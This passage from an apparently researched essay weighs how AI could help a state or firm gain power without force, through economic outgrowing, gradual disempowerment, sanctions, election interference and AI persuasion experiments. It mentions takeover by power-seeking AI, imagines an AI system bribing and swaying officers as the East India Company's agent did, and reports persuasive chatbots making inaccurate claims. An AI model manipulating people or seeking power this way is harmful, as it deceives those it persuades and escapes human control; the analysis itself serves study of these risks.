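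Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. Imitating a technology is easier than discovering it, which is partly how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. The Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods developed by American companies. To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its own firms from making profitable sales abroad that they would be competing fiercely to make. AI thinking is also most valuable when it directs workers and machines, most of which are outside any one country. German factories that followed instructions from American AI systems would still be in Germany, as would the robots they built. So Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. He can imagine such an effort by a small group after a coup, or by a bloc of allies that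 extended today's export controls on AI chips.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion thought Davidson overestimated others' ability to copy the leader's products. If the leader's AI made progress 100 times faster than humans could, a human engineer in Germany would still need months to take a product apart and understand it, and by then the product would be obsolete. Davidson replied that German engineers would have AI too, bought either from the leader or from a rival a few months behind. Who is right depends on whether the followers get comparable AI before the leader has built most of the world's new factories. As a rough estimate, the last row of the table shows that if copying lifts everyone else's growth to 20%, the leader needs 41 years instead of 14, and it would be hard to hold a bloc together or keep a secret for that long.

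Foreign governments could also tax what the leader's companies produce on their territory. This works less well if the profit takes the form of a licence fee paid abroad. In the computer model of automation in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), ordinary corporate taxes, robot taxes and taxes on computing mostly fail to capture the fees that a country pays to foreign owners of AI, while a levy at the point of sale or payment captures them. Without such a levy, ownership of the importing country's capital gradually moves abroad. This could produce something like outgrowing without the leader needing to hoard technology, because it would sell AI to everyone and buy up assets with the proceeds. But the model also suggests that a government with the right tax could slow the process.

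An economic lead might not last, because Davidson expects growth to stop once technology reaches its limits, and other countries would then catch up. The leader could avoid this by claiming resources that nobody yet owns, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's energy, its lead could become permanent. Other countries would have a strong reason to prevent that, and Davidson leaves open whether the first country to arrive could take more than its share.

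### Why governments and firms listen to people

A country's citizens could lose influence even if its economy does not outgrow its neighbours'. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and markets serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Elections and consumer choice are visible forms of this dependence, but governments and markets also need millions of people to do the work, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. AI could weaken this dependence in several places.

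The most familiar argument is about work. Firms need workers, so they pay wages, and they decide what to produce based on what workers buy. Consumer spending is about 70% of US output, and the share of output that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved on to others, but if AI can do almost every task more cheaply, people have nowhere to move to. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. This pattern is dangerous because workers might feel no need to defend themselves until they had lost the power to strike.

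A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and protect their inventions. The historian Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their citizens partly because they needed taxes, workers and soldiers. If a government got most of its revenue from AI companies' profits, it could neglect its citizens without losing much money.

Governments also need soldiers and police, who could refuse orders. Like Arendt, Kulveit and colleagues worry about robot soldiers. They add that AI surveillance could let a government predict and stop protests before they grew large enough to matter.

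Governments also depend on everyday consent. Most people pay taxes and follow rules without anyone forcing them, and officials use judgement when they apply the law. AI could draft laws, interpret them and run the offices that carry them out. Citizens would still vote, but politicians might follow AI advice on what to pass, and laws might become too complicated for anyone to challenge without AI. Elections would then have less and less effect on what the state did.

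People could lose control to AI without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its defence may fear falling behind. Young people have less reason to learn skills that AI will soon have, which makes them easier to replace. Kulveit and colleagues expect some people to notice the problem, but they think each attempt to fix it could move it elsewhere. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on it just as it stops needing them.

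Economic control through AI could lead to a milder or a harsher outcome. In the milder one, people are richer than today but have little say in what the economy does. In the harsher one, AI firms outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford basic goods even though the economy is booming. The milder outcome is more plausible and also harder to resist, since most measures of prosperity would look excellent.

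Davidson doubts that this is a separate danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he writes that he knows of no version that ends with all humans losing influence, doesn't rely on misaligned AI, and is as plausible as an AI-enabled coup or a takeover by power-seeking AI. If AI systems do what their owners want, it is hard to see why the owners would lose control. They would get richer, and power would become more concentrated. Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning each system is not enough, because a system can faithfully serve a ministry or a company while the institution drifts away from what any person wants. This seems possible for a large bureaucracy, where even today nobody fully controls the result. Davidson's objection is stronger for heads of government and company founders, who have the motive and the authority to notice when an institution stops obeying them.

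### The comparison with oil states

The best evidence for the link between taxes and responsiveness comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Political scientists call them rentier states because their income is more like rent from an asset than a share of their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), is built on this comparison and argues that AI could do to most countries what oil has done to some. The title comes from an earlier post by Drago, who used it as a name for Laine's claim that labour-replacing AI weakens society's incentives to care about people.

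On this argument, a government or company invests in people when it expects a return, such as taxes or profits, or when people can threaten its hold on power. Oil gives a government money without a productive population, so it has less reason to build schools. AI that replaced most workers would give the same kind of income to every government that could tax it. Drago and Laine think the effect would be stronger than oil's, because an oil state still needs people to run its offices and army, and because oil runs out, which gives the government a reason to prepare its people for other work.

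Oil wealth does not always have this effect, though, and Oman is one exception. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which argues that governments should tax the use of AI before they lose the incentive to do so, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is badly wrong about Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had a similar resource income of slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were desperately poor in 1971. By 2010 child mortality in Oman had fallen from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9, while Equatorial Guinea's had fallen only from 263 to 109. Norway, another exception, was a stable democracy with capable institutions before it found oil, and its government invested the money in a fund for the whole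 country.

Eibl and Hertog argue that the two autocracies differed because rulers who feared revolt shared the oil money and rulers who felt safe kept it. If they are right, losing economic value does not by itself make people powerless, because people who can endanger a government can still pressure it to share. Drago and Laine accept this but expect AI to remove that threat as well, through surveillance and cheap armed drones. So in an autocracy the intelligence curse depends on physical force for its worst results, while in a democracy it depends on voters failing to do what Norwegians did.

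### Who enforces ownership

One reply to these arguments is that people don't need wages if they own assets. Retired people live on savings and pensions, and a population that owned shares in AI companies could live on those. Some economists want to guarantee such ownership, and *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes a proposal called universal basic capital, which would give every citizen a stake in the economy's assets.

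Ownership also has weaknesses. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that the English landed aristocracy owned much of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs, because it owned the wrong things. They also cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who warn that humans could become too weak to defend their property rights. Shares have value only while courts recognise them and somebody enforces the courts' orders. People who live entirely on dividends depend on this legal protection much more than people who could go back to work.

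The same fact threatens the dominant company at least as much. If a company came to own most of a country's factories, the government could tax them, break the company up or take them over. Davidson admits that the government would have strong reasons to act, because industrial power on that scale could be turned into military power. The company would have to spend the crucial months lobbying, fighting competition lawsuits and making the government dependent on its services. It also could not move or hide its factories. The objection is weaker between countries, since no world government can seize a leading state's assets. But a leading state still relies on other governments to respect its companies' property abroad.

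Voters are the other safeguard. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, points out that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It suggests that governments could tax AI systems heavily without discouraging work as much as taxes on people do, since AI systems may have no interest in leisure, and could give the money to people who had lost their jobs. This is a good answer to the loss of income but a weaker one to the loss of influence, for the reason Kulveit and colleagues give about state support. Voting protects people only if it still changes what governments do, and the two sides mostly make different assumptions about whether it will.

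Opposition could also come from outside parliament. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios because every feedback in them makes matters worse. He objects that the people in these scenarios do not organise, riot or change their minds, although past technologies met constant resistance. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people still decide whether to go through it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it would fail. If Jedlička is right, a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but people would not necessarily win. He expects the arrival of AI to bring serious social conflict. Such a conflict could easily turn violent, and the result would then depend on weapons.

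### What outgrowing leaves to force

Davidson presents outgrowing as a way to reach a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination, without aggression towards other countries. He sets aside the question of whether those countries would fight to prevent it. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected in the LessWrong discussion that this question can't be set aside. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States still can't dictate to either, because both could respond with nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead, which would probably at some point let the leader destroy its rivals' ability to strike back.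 He may be right, but in that case the leader would dominate through military capability funded by its economy.

Outgrowing other countries is also in tension with controlling them. Economic control means that others must comply or go without the controlling country's goods. To stay ahead, Davidson's leader has to limit trade and keep its technology to itself, and countries that already live without its goods have little to lose by refusing its demands. In the arithmetic above, the other countries are 50% richer than when the race began.

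A leader could avoid this by selling AI as a service that customers can't copy. It could then cut off customers that disobey, as governments already do with sanctions and chokepoints. This dependence is the most plausible route from economic superiority to control without an attack. But it takes time to build, and customers would notice it growing. A country under threat could seize local data centres, go back to older methods at some loss, or turn to a rival supplier. The leader would need at least enough military strength to stop anyone from taking the machines.

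Inside one country, the harsher forms of gradual disempowerment openly use force, through automated police and soldiers. The milder form comes closer to domination without force. The police are still human and nobody threatens anyone, but people lose their influence because undoing the arrangement would cost too much. However, a country with human police, human soldiers and working elections can still take back the decisions it has delegated. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a route from delegation to control in which this ability is the last to be lost.

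Some defenders of the gradual argument compare humanity's future to the British monarchy, which still gives its name to the tax office but has no say over the revenue. The monarchy lost its power partly through force, however. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne when an army landed from the Netherlands. Later monarchs gave up the rest of their powers with those examples in mind.

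Armed forces could also become dependent on AI. If AI systems that nobody else could operate handled an army's pay, fuel and spare parts, its officers could occupy a power station and still be unable to run it. How long the army could hold out would depend on its stocks and on how many people could still do the work by hand.

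## The historical record of pressure without force

Nobody has yet forced an army to accept terms by switching off the AI systems that pay and supply it. But governments have cut each other off from goods and money many hundreds of times and paid for election campaigns in other countries, and unarmed crowds have brought governments down. Scholars' counts of these cases differ, sometimes by a factor of eight, mostly because the scholars disagree about how much credit pressure deserves when soldiers are also involved.

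### Sanctions

Sanctions are the closest historical test of economic control, because one government tells another to comply or lose trade or finance. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) examined 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, and counted them as 204 observations because some had several targets or aims. It scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. An observation counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, and 70 of the 204 (34%) did.

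A 3 on each scale is enough for a case to count as a success, though Hufbauer and colleagues say the resulting score of 9 means only a modest contribution to a partly realised goal. The success rate also depends on the aim. Sanctions with a limited aim, such as the release of a political prisoner, succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% for attempts to change a regime and 21% for attempts to stop a minor military adventure.

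In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, the political scientist Robert Pape (1997) reviewed the 1990 edition of the same study, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted five of them. He credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the concession followed the sanctions or the threat of them, and nothing else explained it better. He attributed 18 of the 40 to force. Six of those targets lost a war, seven gave way to a military threat, and five governments fell in coups or assassinations with foreign backing. He found no real concession in eight other cases, classed six as commercial disputes, and judged three too uncertain to classify.

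In 1948 India put economic pressure on the princely state of Hyderabad, then conquered it in four days. The 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* listed the case as a sanctions success, while Pape attributed the result to the army. He also attributed the outcome in Rhodesia to force. Its white minority government lived with sanctions for ten years without much trouble and sought terms only after guerrillas based in Mozambique and aided by the Soviet Union and China had worn it down.

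Pape also defined sanctions more narrowly. He left out trade wars, in which a state wants better commercial terms, and economic warfare, which aims to weaken an enemy's army. By his count, including the trade disputes would still give at most nine successes, so most of the gap comes from the treatment of force. Pape's rule on force is the right one for judging whether economic pressure can win a large conflict by itself. However, he checked the claimed successes and did not look for missed successes among the claimed failures, so his recount could hardly have raised the success rate. His five successes are also mostly small. In one, the Soviet Union released six British prisoners, and in another Canada agreed not to move its embassy in Israel.

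In the later edition of their study, Hufbauer and colleagues still put the success rate of sanctions at 34%, but their advice is close to Pape's. They warn presidents not to count on sanctions alone. Sanctions against hostile countries succeeded in nine cases, or 19% of the time, and seven of those successes involved military force or the threat of it.

Newer estimates of how often sanctions succeed are higher. The Global Sanctions Data Base, which economists in Europe and the United States maintain, covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. The New York Times (2022) reported, based on an earlier release, that about half of sanctions' aims were at least partly achieved and 35% were completely achieved.

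| Count | Cases | Who or what decides success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues, 1990 edition | 115, from 1914 to 1990 | Two scores that multiply to 9 or more out of 16 | 34% |
| Pape | The same 115 | Three conditions, including no better explanation | 4%, or 6% of the 85 cases he considers valid |
| Hufbauer and colleagues, 2007 edition | 204 observations, from 1914 to 2000 | Same scores as in 1990 | 34% |
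| Global Sanctions Data Base, as The New York Times reported it | Imposed sanctions from 1950 on | Mainly what the sanctioning side announced | About 50% at least partly, 35% completely |

The higher figures rest on weaker evidence. The database takes outcomes from the public documents and announcements of the governments that imposed the sanctions (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024, *Economic Sanctions*), and those governments have reasons to declare victory when they want to stop. The success rate also depends on whether unfinished cases are counted. Of the 455 cases that cite human rights, about 40% are still in place, another 40% or so ended in full or partial success, 5% ended in a settlement and 15% failed. The success rate is therefore 40% of all cases but about two thirds of finished ones. Attempts to destabilise a regime, the aim closest to domination, failed more often than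 they succeeded or led to a settlement. Chatham House (2025) was still asking governments to develop a measure of whether sanctions work.

All of these counts leave out most of the cases in which a threat was enough. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, point out that a target that foresees the damage may give in to the threat, so the sanctions are never imposed. Lists of imposed sanctions therefore consist largely of cases in which the target had already decided to hold out. Bapat and colleagues used a different database of 888 threatened or imposed sanctions from 1971 to 2000, and ran 262,143 statistical models with every combination of 18 possible causes of success. Two causes were consistently linked to success at every stage: severe costs to the target and the involvement of international institutions. Pape, by contrast, found no significant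 link between economic loss and success in his own recoded cases, and noted that Iraq lost 48% of its national product for over five years without giving in.

The threat problem is the best reason to think the record understates economic power. A country that depends on a neighbour may adjust its policies before anyone threatens it, and no database would record it. Pape suggested studying landlocked states for signs of this. The two most dependent targets on his list are ambiguous cases. Lesotho, which South Africa surrounds, conceded in 1983, but South Africa was also sending commandos across the border. Nepal agreed to consult India on defence after India had partly closed the border for 13 months. Pape counted this as a success, although he thought the change of government that led to it was mainly about democracy.

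Larger economies had less advantage in imposing sanctions than one would expect from the outgrowing argument. In the median case studied by Hufbauer and colleagues, the sanctioning side's economy was nearly 105 times the size of the target's, but whether the ratio was 10 or 200 made little difference. Good relations beforehand helped more, because friends and trading partners had more to lose.

Sanctions on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine show how a target can reduce economic pressure by trading more with other countries. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, estimate that Russia's trade with the sanctioning countries fell by about 24% relative to its trade with countries that imposed none. Its trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than ordinary rerouting would explain, perhaps enough to offset the loss. China and India's combined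 share of Russia's crude oil exports rose from 26% in 2021 to close to 75% in early 2023. Felbermayr and colleagues recall that specialists agreed almost universally in 2022 that the sanctions would do serious economic damage but would not make Russia leave Ukraine.

A country that depended on a foreign AI service would be in a position more like Lesotho's if no other supplier sold a comparable service, and more like Russia's if a rival supplier did.

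### Foreign interference in elections

In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016), the political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 occasions between 1946 and 2000 when the United States or the Soviet Union, later Russia, deliberately helped one side in another country's national election. The United States was responsible for 81 and Moscow for 36. These interventions took place in about one in nine of the competitive elections for national executives in those years. The methods included campaign money, advice, smears against opponents, and public promises or threats about aid. About two thirds of the interventions were secret.

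Levin compared these elections with others, allowing for the economy and other influences on the vote, and estimated that help from a great power raised the favoured side's vote share by about 3 percentage points on average. He also found that open interventions worked better than secret ones. A shift of 3% of voters from the winner to the loser would have reversed the result of seven of the fourteen American presidential elections between 1960 and 2012. It would not have changed the outcome of the Italian election of 1948, the most famous case of American intervention, because the Christian Democrats beat the alliance of communists and socialists by about 17 points.

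The estimate has weaknesses that more data would not easily fix. Great powers choose which elections to intervene in, and they usually need a local party willing to take their help, so those elections differ from others in ways a statistical model may miss. The estimate is also an average, which hides individual failures. Two weeks before Argentina's 1946 election, the US State Department published a booklet accusing Juan Perón of links to Nazi Germany. Perón campaigned on the slogan "Braden or Perón", which named the American diplomat behind the booklet, and won.

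Helping an ally win an election also gives a foreign power much less than control of the country. The new government still has its own voters, army and interests, and it may need help again at the next election. Levin's estimate of 3 points includes more than the effect of persuasion, because a threat to cut off food aid changes votes by changing what voters stand to lose. It therefore can't be meaningfully added to the effects of AI-written messages.

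### Movements without weapons

Unarmed people have removed governments fairly often. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, published as an article in 2008 and a book in 2011, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Each campaign aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. A campaign succeeded if it achieved its demands within a limited time and clearly contributed to the result. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

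Chenoweth and Stephan explain the difference mainly by the number of participants. Almost anyone can join a strike or a boycott, while few people can or will fight in a guerrilla band. The average non-violent campaign had about 200,000 participants, compared with 50,000 for the average violent one. Large and varied crowds include the relatives and neighbours of soldiers and officials, which makes a general's orders harder to give and to obey. Campaigns did much better when members of the security forces changed sides, which fits Arendt's account of why governments fall.

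Critics doubt that armed and non-violent campaigns are as separate as the labels suggest. *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, 2018) argued that many movements classed as non-violent also rioted, and that the riots may have helped. Big movements are also easier to find in the historical record than small ones that the police broke up in a week, which probably makes non-violence look more successful than it was. Even so, much of the gap in success rates would have to disappear before armed campaigns matched non-violent ones.

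The success rate of non-violent campaigns has since fallen. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that 65% succeeded in the 1990s and fewer than 34% in the decade after 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, at about 8%. Chenoweth suggests that governments have learned from each other, but attributes the decline more to changes in the movements themselves. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organisers relied more on street protests, which are easy to call on social media, and less on strikes and other long refusals to cooperate.

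These figures support part of the case for domination through opinion, but the crowds were real people who took risks. Thousands of software personas can make a cause look popular, but they cannot fill a square or shut a port. Removing a government is also easier than governing afterwards against people's will. An operator who started a movement by deception would depend on its members' continued cooperation, which they could withdraw as they had from the government.

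### The East India Company in Bengal

A single case shows the sequence of events better than datasets, which mostly record who won. The English East India Company rose to power in Bengal, then among the richest provinces of India, through a combination of credit, trade, intrigue and troops. William Dalrymple tells the story at length in *The Anarchy* (2019).

The East India Company traded in Bengal for more than a century before it ruled there. In 1717 the Mughal emperor allowed it to trade free of duty for 3,000 rupees a year. Its employees used its duty-free passes for their private business, which cost the nawab, the province's ruler, customs revenue. To buy cloth, the Company brought in silver from Europe and borrowed from the Jagat Seths, a banking family that also controlled the nawab's mint and lent him money. These arrangements brought the Company profit and useful acquaintances at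 court, but not safety. In June 1756 a new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, who objected to the Company's fortifications and its abuse of the passes, marched on Calcutta and took it within days.

Robert Clive and Admiral Charles Watson then arrived from Madras with warships and roughly 2,400 soldiers. They recaptured Calcutta in January 1757, and after more fighting in February the nawab signed a treaty restoring the Company's privileges. In March the British took Chandernagore, the main French post in Bengal.

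Intrigue became decisive only then. Siraj had alienated the Jagat Seths and one of his senior commanders, Mir Jafar. That spring, the Company's agent at court, William Watts, secretly negotiated with them. Mir Jafar agreed to pay the Company 10 million rupees, with further sums for its army and officers, if it made him nawab. When Omichund, a merchant who knew of the plot, demanded a large payment for his silence, Clive showed him a forged copy of the treaty that promised him the money.

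The armies met at Plassey on 23 June 1757. About 3,000 Company troops faced some 50,000, but Mir Jafar and his fellow conspirators commanded most of the nawab's men and kept them out of the fighting. The Company lost about twenty dead. The historian K. M. Panikkar called Plassey a transaction rather than a battle. That is fair, except that the Company needed an army to complete the transaction. Mir Jafar hedged until the day was nearly over, waiting for the outcome of a fight that could not have happened without Clive's troops.

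When Mir Jafar could not pay what he had promised, the Company replaced him in 1760 with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave it the revenues of three districts. Mir Qasim proved capable and trained a new army. When the Company's employees still refused to pay duties on their private trade, he abolished the duties for everyone, which removed their advantage. War followed in 1763, and during it he had the heads of the Jagat Seth banking house killed. The bankers had helped install and remove nawabs, but their money did not protect them from a nawab with soldiers.

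Mir Qasim lost, fled west and found allies, among them the Mughal emperor. The Company's army beat the alliance at Buxar in October 1764, and this time no enemy general had agreed to stand aside. In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. The taxes then paid for the Company's army and for the cloth it shipped to Europe. So the Company gained its hold over Bengal's economy after the battles. Trade and credit had earlier given it money, contacts and a reason to be there, and intrigue had let 3,000 men win one battle that would otherwise have needed a far larger army.

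Watts's role is the part of such a plot that an AI system could most plausibly take over. Watts worked on a few people for a few months, and neither side quite trusted the other. Two days before Plassey, Clive's council of war voted to wait, partly because Mir Jafar's messages were so vague. If an AI system could approach every officer at once, without tiring, and judge each one's fears and the bribe he would accept better than any human agent, it might leave far fewer generals undecided and need fewer than 3,000 soldiers to support it.

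The propagandists, diplomats and agents in these records were human, expensive and often clumsy, so their low success rates are weak evidence about the upper limit of AI-run persuasion. They are better evidence about why the targets held out. Russia found other buyers for its oil, and even a very skilled persuader could not have closed those markets without also winning over the Indian and Chinese governments. Nationalism, which Pape considers the main reason sanctions fail, might be easier for a skilled persuader to weaken. The obedience of soldiers might be too, since it has often failed under pressure from ordinary crowds.

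## Experiments on how well AI persuades

Experimenters give AI and human persuaders the same task and measure how much each changes people's attitudes. For years, the two performed roughly equally. In 2023 Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. According to the summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, AI and human communicators did about equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI did worse at changing intentions.

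Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since proved more persuasive. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments with 4,829 people. Reading a message from a model shifted attitudes even on divisive subjects such as a carbon tax or a ban on assault weapons. Chatting with a model persuades people more than reading a message from it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested both with the same model. A 200-word text moved people 6.1 points, and a chat moved them about 3 points more.

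### AI against expert persuaders

The hardest test so far is a set of four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They ran the experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 and preregistered all four, publishing the design and planned analysis before collecting data. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

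In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a 0–100 scale. Software then paired each of them at random with a human persuader or an AI system in a text chat, without telling them which. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to argue from facts and evidence. The two sides took turns, and the participant could leave after the second exchange. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated the position again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

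| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Did best among 1,154 entrants in a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the issues, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
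| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Returned for about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Every group except the random laypeople competed for a top prize of £1,000, and the debaters and selected laypeople also earned a bonus in each conversation based on how they did relative to AI. Across the three studies, AI moved attitudes by about 12.9 points.

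The coaching was generous. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own past conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect rose by about one point, which is within the range of chance. Against AI's score in the same study, they had trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching and trailed by 4.1 after it. (The table's 4.6 for uncoached debaters uses AI's average over all three studies, which is a little lower.)

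Group averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 318 human persuaders in the first two studies. None had a larger estimated effect than AI, and the best, a coached debater, was 4 points behind. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

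The contest's rules favored the AI, though. Canvassers normally work face to face and debaters normally speak, but here everyone typed to strangers. The software also blocked copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not begin a reply while their partner was still writing. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that this may have made the human persuaders slower than they would be if they could paste in prepared answers. Experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might also do better than the people recruited.

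### Why the AI systems won

Elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while AI's averaged 294 words and took under a second. To test whether this explained AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write at roughly the debaters' length. Under these limits, AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. People talked with the limited AI for as long as with the unlimited one, so shorter conversations don't explain its weaker results.

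Speed and length seem to matter because they let AI make more checkable claims. AI made about 37 such claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Consistent with this, participants rated the limited AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, though 7.5 points higher for seeming human.

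In this explanation, the effect of the limits is better supported than the link with claims because it comes from random assignment. The link with claims is a correlation across groups that also differed in other ways, and nobody varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't tell why more claims would work. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a given person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

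If AI wins arguments about public policy because it makes many more factual claims than its human rivals, its lead is little evidence of how well it would do some of the tasks that matter most for seizing power. In Bengal, for example, William Watts had to judge what a few commanders wanted and feared, and how far he could trust them. The experiments didn't test whether AI can do this.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

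Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published larger experiments in Science in 2025. They aimed instead to find what makes a chatbot more persuasive, and therefore who could build a highly persuasive one. They recruited 76,977 British adults online between December 2024 and May 2025, and each participant talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions.

Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion. Later training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because their later training differed. The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted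 to persuade most. This raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o that was then less than a year old.

A campaign with little money could make a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, which supports the symmetry reply that rivals could match each other. The 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o counts against that reply, because the method behind the gap belongs to one company. Such ownership is part of the argument that suppliers of persuasive AI gain power.

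Instructions also had a large effect. The researchers assigned each chatbot one of eight strategies at random. Chatbots told to use facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that psychologists have recommended, appealing to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

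Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated that combining the best model, instructions, training and personal data would produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The 2026 experiments used mostly newer models, but their average effect was lower, at about 13 to 14 points. This is only a hint that persuasion is approaching a ceiling, because the issues, participants and control conversations differed. Some theories of communication predict a limit to how far anyone can persuade people in a single conversation.

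#### Personal data

The experiments offer little support for the assumption in many warnings about AI propaganda that a machine will study each voter and find the argument that works on that person. In the Science study, the researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained some models on nine further facts such as age, gender and party. On average, this personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

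Tailoring can only work if people respond differently to the same argument. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers dispute this assumption, although most scholars still think tailoring is effective. The small gain in the Science study suggests that people mostly respond alike, at least to arguments about policy. But nine survey answers provide little information for tailoring. Kokotajlo worried about the use of years of private chat logs, and no published experiment has used comparable data.

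#### Accuracy

An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of the AI's claims in the Science study to be accurate. Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue from facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combination of settings that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

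However, false claims do not seem to be what makes a model persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, the false claims appear because a model under pressure to produce 25 facts runs out of good ones. This is mildly reassuring about motives, since a persuader gains nothing by choosing to lie, but much less reassuring about results. In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, so an honest persuader had no advantage that its audience could detect.

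### Voters and candidates

Policy positions are easier to shift than loyalty to a candidate, because many people have hardly thought about the policies. The second large study of 2025, by Lin and colleagues in Nature, tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that promoted one side or the other, and measured changes in opinion and voting intention, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). They did this for the 2024 American presidential election and then for the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections.

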